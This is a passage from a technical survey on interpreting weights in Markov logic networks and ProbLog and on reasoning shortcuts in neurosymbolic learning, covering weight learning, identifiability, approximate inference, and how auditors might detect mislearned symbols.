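Another response is to stop asking people to write weights. Fisseler (2008), in *Toward Markov Logic with Conditional Probabilities*, starts from three probabilities of having a common cold: 0.01 for a person in general, 0.1 for a susceptible person, and 0.6 for a person who has been in contact with someone who has a cold. Fisseler turned each probability into a weight separately and computed the results for two people. The probability of a cold was 0.066 instead of 0.01, and the probability after contact was 0.032 instead of 0.6. Fisseler used the logarithm of each probability, whereas the log-odds reading calls for the logarithm of the odds. Correcting this does not help, because an exact sum over the example's 256 possible worlds then gives 0.0017 and 0.003.

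Part of the problem is the meaning of "if". In logic, "if susceptible, then has a cold" is true of everyone who is not susceptible. For the formula to be true of only 10% of people, the other 90% must be susceptible and free of colds. That is very different from saying that one susceptible person in ten has a cold. Fisseler built a data set of 100 imaginary people for each reading and fitted weights to both. The probability that a susceptible person has a cold was 0.011 in the model based on the logical reading and 0.0997 in the other. A user who sets weights by writing down how often each formula should hold, as Richardson and Domingos suggest, could easily confuse the two readings.

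Fisseler proposes attaching conditional probabilities to the rules directly. Many probability distributions may satisfy a given set of such statements, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those statements. The weights still exist, but the computer calculates them. In the cold example, the internal weight for contact was 37.2 with two people, 22.3 with three and 13.4 with four, while the probability written on the rule stayed at 0.6. The weights still depend on domain size, but the reader sees only the probability, which keeps its meaning as the domain size changes.

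One drawback is that models of realistic size are too large for exact calculation, so both finding the weights and answering questions afterwards require approximation. Another is that the statements may contradict one another. Fisseler gives two rules that, once grounded, assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the same conditional, and no distribution satisfies both. Such contradictions may help an audit, because they leave the system with no model until somebody resolves them. In Thimm's example, by contrast, the conflict over Nixon produced a probability of 0.5 without any warning.

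ProbLog avoids the problem differently, by attaching its probabilities to independent facts. The 0.1 in front of burglary is the probability of a burglary before any evidence arrives. It stays 0.1 if the programmer adds rules about alarms, neighbours or insurance, or models a town with a thousand houses. An auditor can compare each number separately with police records or a geological survey.

The probabilities of derived statements still depend on how many objects there are. If each of a person's infected contacts independently passes on the flu with probability 0.1, the person catches it with probability 0.1 from one contact, 0.65 from ten and 0.99997 from a hundred. But this growth matches what the program appears to mean, and the 0.1 means the same thing however many contacts there are. Koponen notes that researchers have proved fairly general results about how directed models, including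 probabilistic logic programs, behave as domains grow, and that much less is known about Markov logic.

The weights depend on an assumption of independence. Suppose that earthquakes attract looters. Burglaries and earthquakes are then no longer independent, and the programmer has to describe the connection, for instance by adding that an earthquake leads to looting with probability 0.3. If the chance of an earthquake is 0.2, the total probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.94, or 0.154. The original 0.1 now covers only burglaries with other causes, and an auditor needs to notice that change.

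Some dependencies have no natural direction. Koponen's example is flu in a population, where each person's chance of being ill depends on how many others are ill. A Markov logic network can express this with the flu predicate alone, but the directed models Koponen compares it with cannot. Richardson and Domingos note that a Bayesian network's parameters are probabilities only because the network forbids cycles and restricts how its parts may combine. They call the ban on cycles especially troublesome for models of relations. In their view, weights that are hard to interpret are an unavoidable side effect of greater flexibility.

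ProbLog's independence assumption also applies to neural predicates, whose outputs may well depend on one another. An auditor can check every number in a ProbLog program against the world and still be misled, because the independence assumption is built into the language and isn't written in the program.

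## What does learning the weights from data do to their meaning?

Developers usually write the rules themselves or have a program find them, then learn the weights by fitting the model to a database. A learned weight therefore rests on evidence, which an expert's guess may not. But the evidence bears on all the rules together, so it is hard to tell how it affected any one weight.

### What the learner matches

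Standard training looks for the weights that make the observed data most probable. In Markov logic, the logarithm of that probability is Σ wᵢnᵢ − log Z, where nᵢ is the number of true groundings of rule i in the data. If wᵢ rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate nᵢ. The second term grows at a rate equal to the average number of true groundings over all possible worlds, with each world counted according to its probability. The slope is therefore

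∂ log P(data) / ∂wᵢ = nᵢ − E[nᵢ]

which is the observed count minus the count that the model expects. Training raises the weight of a rule that holds more often in the data than the model expects, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the two counts agree for every rule. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, note that this search cannot get stuck on a false peak, although it may be extremely slow.

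Suppose a database has 100 people, of whom 20 smoke and 40 wear glasses. Smoking is unrelated to wearing glasses, so 8 of the 20 smokers wear them. The rule Smokes(x) ⇒ Glasses(x) is true of 88 people: the 80 non-smokers and those 8. If a weight were the log odds that its rule holds, this rule's weight would be about 2. When the rule is the only one in the model, training gives it a weight of 0.89, because even a weight of 0 would make it true 75% of the time. When the model also contains the plain formulas Smokes(x) and Glasses(x), each with its own weight, the rule gets a weight of 0. The two plain formulas reproduce the shares of smokers and glasses wearers, and from those shares alone the model already predicts that the rule holds for 88 people.

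Zero is a sensible result, since smoking and wearing glasses are unrelated in this data. If only 5 of the smokers wore glasses, and the total number of people with glasses stayed at 40, the rule would be true of 85 people and its weight would be −0.85. The negative weight makes sense to a reader who knows the other formulas in the model, because it measures the association they leave unexplained. But someone who took it for a degree of belief in the rule would wrongly conclude that the rule is improbable under the model, even though most people satisfy it.

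The weights also depend on which statements the model is trained to predict. Lowd and Domingos train their models to predict some statements from others, which earlier work had found more accurate than modelling everything at once. If the given facts settle whether a formula is true, its observed and expected counts always agree, so training never changes its weight. Training a system to predict whether people wear glasses from whether they smoke would therefore leave the weight on Smokes(x) at its starting value. If that value were 0, an auditor who asked the system how common smoking is would get the answer 50%, although 20% of the people in the training data smoke.

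Rules with many groundings tend to get small weights. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* gives the example of predicting a film's genre. A rule about the film's country of origin counts once, while a rule about its female actors counts 70 times if there are 70 of them. A learner compensates with a smaller weight on the actor rule, but no single weight suits both a film with 5 female actors and one with 70.

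### Different weights, same model

In logic, "smokers get cancer" and "people without cancer do not smoke" are the same statement, because only a smoker without cancer makes either of them false. Suppose that two volunteers contribute one version each, and the learner gives them the weights w₁ and w₂. The two rules have the same number n of true groundings in every world, so together they add (w₁ + w₂)n to the world's score, and only the sum of the weights matters. The weights 3 and −1 therefore define the same distribution as 1 and 1, and in both models a smoker has cancer with probability 0.881. But an auditor would read 3 and −1 as a strong rule next to one that the model seems to treat as false, and 1 and 1 as two mild rules that agree.

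More data would not help distinguish the two pairs, because both give any data the same probability. The slope is also the same for both rules, so training changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The general condition appears in Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*. The best weights are sure to be unique only if no rule's count is a fixed combination of the other counts plus a constant. Duplicates are easy to spot, but other violations are not. Lowd and Domingos built a model that sorts university web pages into categories such as course or faculty. For every word and every category it has two rules, here with "homework" and "course":

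- If the page contains "homework", it is a course page.
- If the page does not contain "homework", it is a course page.

On any page, one of these rules is true because its "if" part is false, and the other is true only if the page is a course page. So the pair contributes two true groundings for a course page and one for any other page, whether or not the word appears. The same holds for "syllabus" and every other word, so raising both "homework" weights by 5 and lowering both "syllabus" weights by 5 would leave every probability in the model unchanged. An auditor who ranked words by the weight on their first rule would therefore be relying on values that the data do not determine. The difference between a word's two weights can be interpreted safely, but the auditor could not tell this from a list of 10,891 weights.

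The usual response is to add a prior that penalises large weights. Lowd and Domingos use a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whose penalty grows with the square of each weight. The penalty is smaller for 1 and 1 (squares adding up to 2) than for 3 and −1 (10), so the result is at least unique. L1 regularisation, which penalises absolute values instead, sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list to read. For exact duplicates, though, it penalises 1 and 1, 2 and 0, and 0 and 2 equally.

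As a side effect, priors make training stop a little before the observed and expected counts agree. A Gaussian prior also penalizes a total weight of 2 less when it is spread over two copies of a rule than when one copy carries all of it, so a redundant line in the rule set can change what the system learns.

### Shortcuts in training

The expected count is a sum over all possible worlds, which is too large to compute for models of realistic size. On the data from the Washington computer science department, 24 hours of sampling did not produce reliable estimates, and the researchers estimated that a full training run would take 20 to 400 days. They used pseudo-likelihood instead, and training took 16 minutes.

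Pseudo-likelihood is easier to compute. For each statement in the database, the learner computes the probability of the recorded value given the recorded values of all the statements that share a rule with it, and multiplies these probabilities. To predict whether Anna smokes, it looks up whether each of her friends does. According to Wainwright, the method finds the right weights under suitable assumptions given enough data, but uses the data less efficiently. When the system is used, however, nobody may know whether Anna's friends smoke, so the system has to work that out from their friends. Lowd and Domingos warn that pseudo-likelihood can give poor results when a query needs long chains of inference like this.

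Another shortcut, the voted perceptron, replaces the expected count with the count in the single most probable world. Suppose 82 of 100 smokers have cancer and the only rule is that smokers get cancer. Exact training would settle near the familiar weight of 1.5. But under any positive weight, all 100 smokers have cancer in the most probable world. The observed count is 18 lower, so the weight falls. Once it drops below zero, no smokers have cancer in the most probable world, and the weight jumps up again. It hovers around zero, and the average that the method returns depends on the size of the training steps, with almost no influence from the 82%. On both of their data sets, Lowd and Domingos found that the voted perceptron learned more slowly and produced less accurate models than the best methods. The best methods estimate the expected counts from a few samples, use the same samples to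 estimate how much each count varies, and adjust the training steps to match. Contrastive divergence, which samples but makes no such adjustment, was also slower and less accurate than the best methods.

The adjustment helps because the training problems are badly conditioned, meaning that no single step size suits all the weights. The Cora data set that Lowd and Domingos used has 1,295 citations of 132 computer science papers, and the task is to match citations of the same paper. The model has 6,141 weights, many of them for single words, and over 3 million groundings. The number of true groundings varies far more for some rules than for others. At the start of training, the largest variance was over 600,000 times the smallest; for the web pages, it was about 7,000 times.

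If a rule's count hardly varies, the data determine its weight only loosely. If the Cora ratio still held at the end of training, the data would determine one weight about 775 times as precisely as another (the square root of 600,000), yet a printout would show both to the same number of decimals. A weight may also be small because training stopped before it had moved far. Lowd and Domingos tried giving each weight its own step size. This helped greatly on Cora, but on the web pages it made the weights of rules about links converge much more slowly than those of rules about words, and accuracy fell.

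### Weights that suit one algorithm

If a learner relies on approximate inference, it adjusts the weights until the approximate answers fit the data. For example, an algorithm that double-counts evidence might give a weight of 0.75 the effect that 1.5 should have. To match the 82% of smokers in the data who have cancer, training would settle on 0.75. The system would then correctly answer 82%, but an auditor who ran exact inference with the learned weight would get 68%.

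In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, Kulesza and Pereira construct a case in which even the signs of the weights depend on the inference algorithm. Their model is a Markov random field, which is what a Markov logic network becomes after grounding. It has two statements of type A, with score α, and two of type B, with score β. The four are connected so strongly that they must be all true or all false. Exact inference makes them true if α + β is positive. Loopy belief propagation, a popular approximation, repeatedly updates each statement based on its neighbours. It slightly favours the B statements because they are connected to each other, so in effect it uses α + 1.089β instead.

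There are two training examples and two weights, w₁ and w₂. In the first example, α = w₁ and β = 0.95w₂, and the correct answer is "false". In the second, α = w₂ and β = 0.95w₁, and the correct answer is "true".

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Algorithm | Score, first example | Score, second example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | exact | −0.05 | 0.05 | both right |
| (−1, 1) | loopy | 0.035 | −0.035 | both wrong |
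| (1, −1) | exact | 0.05 | −0.05 | both wrong |
| (1, −1) | loopy | −0.035 | 0.035 | both right |

A reader would take the weights (1, −1) to mean that the first feature counts in favour of "true" and the second against. The model defines them that way, but under exact inference these weights get both training examples wrong. They would work with loopy belief propagation, but the perceptron, a standard learner, cannot find them when it uses that method. Each pass through the data moves its weights by (−0.05, 0.05), away from (1, −1).

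Kulesza and Pereira chose these numbers to produce the reversal, and the margins are small. They also prove that with a different approximation, based on linear programming, the perceptron finds working weights if any exist. But in another of their examples, no weights give the right answers with this approximation, even though it always comes within a factor of 1.5 of the best score. With exact inference, setting all the weights to 1 would work.

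Wainwright recommends that if a system will have to approximate its answers to new queries, its weights should be fitted with the same approximation, even though this yields the wrong weights however much data there is. The errors made in learning partly cancel the errors made in prediction. Wainwright proves this for a class of convex approximations, and also proves that their answers change only by a limited amount when the weights change a little. An engineer who wants accurate predictions should follow this advice, but the system's weights will then, by design, misdescribe the process behind the data. An audit of such a system has to assess the weights and the algorithm together, and a later upgrade to a better algorithm could make the predictions worse.

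### Weights chosen for their results

If the user wants accurate predictions, likelihood is itself only a proxy for accuracy. Srinivasan, Dickens and colleagues (2021) show this in *A taxonomy of weight learning methods for statistical relational learning* with a PSL model of 100 invented people. One of its rules predicts whether a person smokes from their own features, and the other from their friends. The weights that ranked people best, 0.1 and 0.000001, did not have the highest likelihood.

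They therefore propose to search for weights directly. Each method tries different settings, runs MAP inference with each, scores the answers on the measure that matters, and keeps the best setting. The four methods differ in how they pick the next setting. Two sample at random, one from a grid and one from a continuous range. Hyperband abandons unpromising settings early, and Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to estimate where better settings might lie. Srinivasan and colleagues compared these with the established methods on five data sets. The table gives some of the results for PSL, with random search, which tried at most 50 settings, representing the new methods.

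| Task and measure | Likelihood | Pseudo-likelihood | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jester: which jokes users like (AUROC) | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.744 |
| LastFM: which artists users like (AUROC) | 0.548 | 0.552 | 0.572 |
| Citeseer: topics of papers (accuracy) | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Cora: topics of papers (accuracy) | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Epinions: who trusts whom (F1) | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.712 |

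AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true. Bayesian optimisation was the most consistent method and reached 0.761 on the jokes. Search clearly helped on some tasks, but on Cora and Epinions the method of choosing the weights made little difference.

Srinivasan and colleagues don't report the weights, so we can't tell from these near ties how far apart the winning settings were. But they give other evidence that many settings perform similarly. When they ran each search from 30 random starting points, the F1 score on Epinions varied by only 0.001 or 0.002. On Citeseer, they describe accuracy as fairly flat, so small changes in the weights make little difference.

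They also prove that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the result of MAP inference. The weights (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1) therefore give the same answers, while (0.1, 0.0001) may give different ones, although its values are closer to (0.1, 0.1). For this reason, their search compares weights by their ratios, and draws candidates from a surface on which the squares of the weights add up to 1. With 20 equally important rules, each weight would be 0.22 whatever the data. In a Markov logic network, a weight of 0.1 read as log odds means a probability of 0.525, and a weight of 10 means 0.99995. But a search that scores only MAP answers gives the same score to a network with all weights at 0.1 and one with all weights at 10. An auditor of such a system may compare the weights with one another, allowing for how many groundings each rule has, but should ignore their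 absolute size.

### When a program writes the rules too

In all of these cases a person had at least written the rules. Kok and Domingos (2009) learn the rules as well in *Learning Markov Logic Network Structure via Hypergraph Lifting*. Their program groups similar objects in a database and looks for chains of true statements that connect the groups. In a university department, for instance, professors tend to advise the students who assist on their courses. This gives a chain of three statements: professor p advises student s, p teaches course c, and s assists on c.

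The program turns each chain into candidate rules by joining its statements with "or" and negating them in every possible combination. Three statements give eight rules, and five give 32. One of the eight amounts to "if p advises s and teaches c, then s assists on c", which anyone in the department would understand. Another is that for every professor, student and course, p advises s, or p teaches c, or s assists on c. This is false for almost every combination of the three, but including it with a negative weight can still improve the model's fit. Each combination breaks exactly one of the eight rules, so if all eight stayed in the model, adding 10 to each of their weights would not change the model's probabilities.

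A candidate rule survives if it predicts the data better than its shorter parts do. The program then adds the survivors one at a time, relearns all the weights after each addition, and keeps a rule if the overall fit improves. The weight on a rule can therefore change whenever the program adds another. Apart from a penalty on length, nothing in this procedure favours rules that people would find natural.

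The learned rules scored 0.69 on a film database, against 0.47 and 0.41 for two earlier programs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true statements without false alarms. On the Washington department's data, the three scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18. Kok and Domingos print none of the learned rules, so a reader cannot judge how many resemble the sensible one about teaching assistants. In the first experiments on the Washington data, rules written by people outperformed those found by an older learning program. With learned weights, the volunteers' 96 formulas scored 0.215 at predicting who advises whom. Adding the older program's rules lowered this to 0.152, and that program's rules alone scored 0.035.

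A neural network can also set the weights, giving each grounding its own weight based on the features of the objects in it. The network might give the smoking rule a weight of 3 for Anna, 0.2 for Bob and −3 for Carol. If no other rules apply, the probability of cancer given smoking would be 0.953 for Anna, 0.550 for Bob and 0.047 for Carol. These differences can be reasonable if the network has picked up on age or family history. But the auditor can no longer learn even the direction of the effect from the line "smoking causes cancer", because it depends on the network, which isn't written as rules. The auditor can still record the weights over many cases and look for reversals like Carol's, much as one would test any other neural network.

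Research on weight learning has barely examined whether learned weights actually mislead people. Lowd and Domingos, Kok and Domingos, and Srinivasan and colleagues all judge their models by predictions, and none asked a person to read the weights and say how the model would behave. The case against reading learned weights rests on proofs and constructed examples, which show that a careful reader can go wrong but not how often readers of real systems do.

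### Keeping the numbers readable

One precaution is to leave some weights out of the joint fit. Lowd and Domingos mention that in earlier work on the Cora citations, Singla and Domingos set the weights for individual words with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word separately, and learned only the remaining weights. A naive Bayes weight has a meaning of its own, which anyone with the data can check without looking at the other rules. If two citations of the same paper share a certain word 30% of the time, and citations of different papers share it 3% of the time, the word is ten times as common among true matches, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

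The earlier model seems to have given up little accuracy. It scored 0.988 at matching citations, while the best methods of Lowd and Domingos, which learned all 6,141 weights together, scored between 0.990 and 0.992. Lowd and Domingos had also added some rules, which may account for part of this small gain.

ProbLog goes further, because the numbers it learns are still the probabilities of particular facts. If a database covers 1,000 nights and records burglaries on 100 of them, the learned probability of a burglary is 0.1. No other rule can take over part of that number, the way the plain formulas took over part of the number for the rule about glasses.

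This holds only as long as the database records the facts themselves. Suppose it records only the alarm, which rang on 280 of the 1,000 nights. Any probabilities for burglary and earthquake that leave a 0.72 chance of neither fit the data equally well. Burglary could have 0.1 and earthquake 0.2, or the other way round, or burglary could have 0.28 and earthquake 0. These are all valid probabilities with clear labels, but at most one of the pairs is right. Police records for some of the nights would show which. DeepProbLog learns to read digits from the same kind of data, which records the sums but not the digits.

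## Do learned symbols mean what their names say?

Suppose DeepProbLog is learning to add, and a pair of images carries the label 10. Nine pairs of digits have that sum, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Training adds up the probabilities that the network gives to these nine pairs and adjusts the network to raise the total. In general, it maximises

log P(answer | input) = log Σ P(symbols | input)

where the sum runs over every combination of symbol values from which the rules derive the right answer. As Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, point out, the total stays the same if probability moves from one of these combinations to another. On this example alone, a network that reads the images as 8 and 2 does as well as one that reads them correctly. Only other examples can correct it.

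If several meanings of a neural predicate lead to the right answers, training does not favor the one that matches its name. An auditor therefore needs to know both answer accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right, and concept accuracy, which is how often the symbols match their intended meaning.

### Swapping 0 and 1

The exclusive-or task is the smallest example. Two images each show a handwritten 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

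| Images show | Network reads | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%. The table covers every possible case, so more data of the same kind would not help.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a standard digit recogniser on this task 20 times. All 20 networks learned to give the right answers, and 11 of them learned the swap. Average concept accuracy was 45%, but this average describes none of the networks, since each one read either nearly all the digits correctly or nearly all of them wrongly. An auditor who read the program would find a correct definition of exclusive-or in every case.

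### Pedestrians as red lights

The same thing can happen with symbols that matter more. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, gives the example of a car that learns from dashboard-camera pictures labelled "stop" or "go". The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians gets every label right, even if the training pictures include all combinations of the two.

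Now suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. A pedestrian steps out, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The new rule is sensible and the system applied it correctly. The network had the same fault in the car, but it had no effect there because both symbols led to the same action.

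Formal verification would not catch this mistake if it relied on the network's own symbols. An engineer could give a valid proof that the ambulance never proceeds when "pedestrian" is true. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss the same example in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* and conclude that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the model's symbols have their specified meanings.

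A network can also satisfy a rule by avoiding the situations in which it applies. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that never sees a labelled 6. Instead, it is given the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image, and then it learns nothing about 6s. Marra and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the only requirement is that the digits in the first two images add up to the digit in the third. A network can meet this requirement by reading every image as 0.

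Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts do no harm if the user only wants right answers on familiar kinds of data. They also say it is hard to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications, though researchers have found them in many benchmark tasks.

### Counting the shortcuts

An engineer can count the possible shortcuts before training anything. The method comes from a 2023 paper by Marconato, Teso and colleagues, and the later introduction explains it. It assumes that the input settles the true values of the symbols, and that these values settle the answer. Let g be a true combination of values, β the rules, and α a function that gives the combination the network reports when the truth is g. Training on answers cannot detect the misreading α if

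β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that pass this test, minus one for the function that reports everything correctly.

In the exclusive-or task, two combinations of digits give the answer 0 and two give the answer 1. A network that processes both images together could output either of two combinations in each of the four cases without changing the answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 functions, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to process each image separately, it can only keep the digits, swap them, label every image 0 or label every image 1. The last two always give the answer 0, which is wrong in two of the four cases, so the swap is the only shortcut.

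In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the count by M^M. One version of the driving task has three symbols (green light, red light and pedestrian) and eight combinations, one meaning "go" and seven meaning "stop". A network that could learn any function of the picture would have 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

If the count is zero, a DeepProbLog-style system that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended symbols. Digit addition, DeepProbLog's best-known demonstration, is unusually safe because the count is zero if one network reads each image separately and the training data include pairs of equal digits. If the network reads the digit d as α(d), fitting the sum of two images of d requires 2α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d.

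Small changes to the task remove this protection. If the labels give only the last digit of each sum, the network can shift every digit by five, reading 0 as 5, 1 as 6 and 7 as 2, because the two shifts add up to ten and leave the last digit unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries and lists arithmetic that wraps around as one source of them. Exclusive-or also wraps around, but with two digits instead of ten.

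Whether a network learns the intended symbols also depends on its training examples. Marconato and colleagues consider a data set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads these digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gets both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the network can get the first one right only by reading 5 correctly, and the other digits follow from that.

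These results concern networks that fit the answers perfectly. For limited data, the introduction presents a guarantee by Wang and colleagues (2023). It applies when one network reads k objects separately and k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets the second condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but exclusive-or doesn't, since two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. The concept error is then at most about the kth root of the answer error, up to a constant factor. With two images, for example, an answer error of 1 in 10,000 limits the concept error to the order of 1 in 100. The number of examples that is enough grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the concept error that the user will accept. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies that number by about 100 with two images and 1,000 with three. Nobody has yet extended this guarantee to networks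 that read a whole scene at once.

### How an auditor could find a shortcut

Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impossible. In 2024 Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks for studying the quality of learned symbols. It includes countrss, a program that turns the definition of a shortcut into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. The estimate has a statistical guarantee, but the method assumes that the network processes each object separately, and it requires information about which combinations of symbols occur in the training data.

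An auditor can test a trained network's symbols directly by comparing them with human labels. Without such labels, the auditor can train several networks on the same answers and check whether their symbols agree. If they disagree, at least one has learned a shortcut, but they may also agree because they all learned the same one. If five networks each independently had an even chance of learning the exclusive-or swap, all five would agree once in 16 attempts on average, and in half of those cases they would all be wrong.

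### Probabilities that carry extra information

A symbol's probability can also carry information about something other than the concept it is named for, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the drivers who supplied the training data sometimes stopped behind braking cars, but the rules mention only red lights and pedestrians. In pictures with a braking car, a green light and no pedestrians, the drivers stopped 30% of the time. The network has no symbol for braking cars, so it can match the data by giving "red light" a probability of 0.3 in these pictures. An auditor would take this for doubt about the colour of the light, even though the network may be able to tell these pictures from ones with red lights perfectly well.

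The theory of shortcuts excludes this case because it assumes that the true symbols contain all the information in the picture that is relevant to the answer. Real rule sets will often omit some of that information.

There is more room for leakage if the component that uses the symbols is also learned. In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts named concepts and a second component predicts the answer from them. If the second component receives probabilities, it can learn to treat 0.6 and 0.9 as different signals, although both would count as "yes". Galván-López and colleagues note that these models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

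A simple check for leakage is to round every symbol's probability to 0 or 1 and measure how much worse the predictions become. In the braking-car example, the rounded system would give "stop" a probability of 0 in pictures where drivers stopped 30% of the time. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a blurred traffic light, so worse predictions are a reason to investigate rather than proof of leakage.

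### Is independence to blame?

If the data don't determine what a symbol means, the network's output could at least reflect that uncertainty. Whether common hybrids can do this is disputed, because they usually treat neural predicates as independent given the images. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that this assumption biases networks towards overconfidence and prevents them from representing uncertainty over several valid options.

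For example, a network might learn exclusive-or from pairs of digit images without ever seeing a digit label. Given images of a 1 and a 0, it should give probability 0.5 to the reading (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). Each image then has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, so if the network treats the two digits as independent, all four readings get probability 0.25. Two of those, (0, 0) and (1, 1), give the wrong answer, so the probability of the right answer falls from 1 to 0.5. A network that assumes independence must therefore either put all its probability on one reading or lose accuracy. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues prove that exceptions to this are extremely rare. One exception is when the answer completely determines one symbol and gives no information about the other.

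In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blamed the 2024 study's training method, which they said used only examples that satisfy the rule. In their own experiment, they represented the red and green lights of a traffic light with two images of handwritten digits, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The label told the system whether at most one light was on. They trained on 3,200 examples, including violations, and saw no bias towards a single solution in the independent model. The bias did appear in a network with one output for each of the four on/off combinations, where whichever output started slightly ahead tended to take most of the probability.

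Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) reply that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts. A violation means that both lights are on, so these examples in effect label both images as 1s, and the network can learn the 0s from there, which leaves no ambiguity. They compared several models on both tasks, including a sequential one that predicts the second digit given the first. They also tried a training method that rewards a network for spreading its probability evenly over all the readings that fit the answer. The table gives percentages, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence in its symbols and how often they are right.

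| Model and training | Traffic lights: answers | Traffic lights: concepts | Exclusive-or: answers | Exclusive-or: concepts | Exclusive-or: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Independent, even spread | 70.6 | 46.3 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Sequential, standard | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, even spread | 99.8 | 88.8 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

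On exclusive-or, the sequential model with standard training was just as overconfident as the model that assumes independence. Adding the even spread kept its answers correct and made its confidence in its symbols much better calibrated. Concept accuracy stayed near 50%, as it should when the data cannot determine the symbols. But on the traffic lights, where the data do determine them, the same training reduced concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%. An engineer would therefore want to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing how to train.

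In November 2026, Marra and colleagues listed the belief that symbols must be independent as a misconception about the field. Markov logic and its neural extensions let symbols depend on one another directly, and DeepProbLog's rules can give several symbols a shared cause. In the exclusive-or program, a programmer could add a single fact, "the names are swapped", that has probability 0.5 and reverses both readings together. The system would then give 0.5 to each valid reading and still answer correctly every time.

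van Krieken and colleagues had already accepted that such additions are possible, and replied that the fixed programs in shared benchmarks do not contain them. The two sides therefore agree on most of the mathematics. For an audit, it matters what the program at hand assumes, and a programmer who adds the "swapped" fact must already have thought of the swap.

### Removing shortcuts

Some remedies need no concept labels. Reading objects separately cut the exclusive-or count from 15 to one, but it requires finding the objects first, which is harder in a street scene than in a pair of digit images. Adding a rule can also help. With a driving rule that red and green lights never appear together, a network could no longer freely confuse red lights with pedestrians, as long as the data include pedestrians at green lights. This wouldn't work for addition, because adding a rule would change what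 addition means. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tests background knowledge about how concepts relate, and finds that such knowledge helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open.

Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share symbols. Marconato and colleagues return to the data set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. Also telling the network whether the first digit is larger rules out reading the digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4, but still allows 3, 6, 4 and 1. They then state that giving the product along with the sum would leave only the correct reading. This is a mistake, since a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right. A shortcut like this is easy to overlook even with four digits and two examples. Training on the sum, the product and the comparison together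 would leave only the correct reading.

A network can also learn to reconstruct the image from its symbols, which discourages it from giving two different digits the same name. It can still swap two digits' names, because it can redraw a 0 from the symbol "1" as long as it always uses "1" for 0.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit all the labelled combinations and misclassify the rest. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there are over a million combinations. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit in one pair carries over to other pairs.

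*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to reduce the number of labels to a handful. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as full labelling would.

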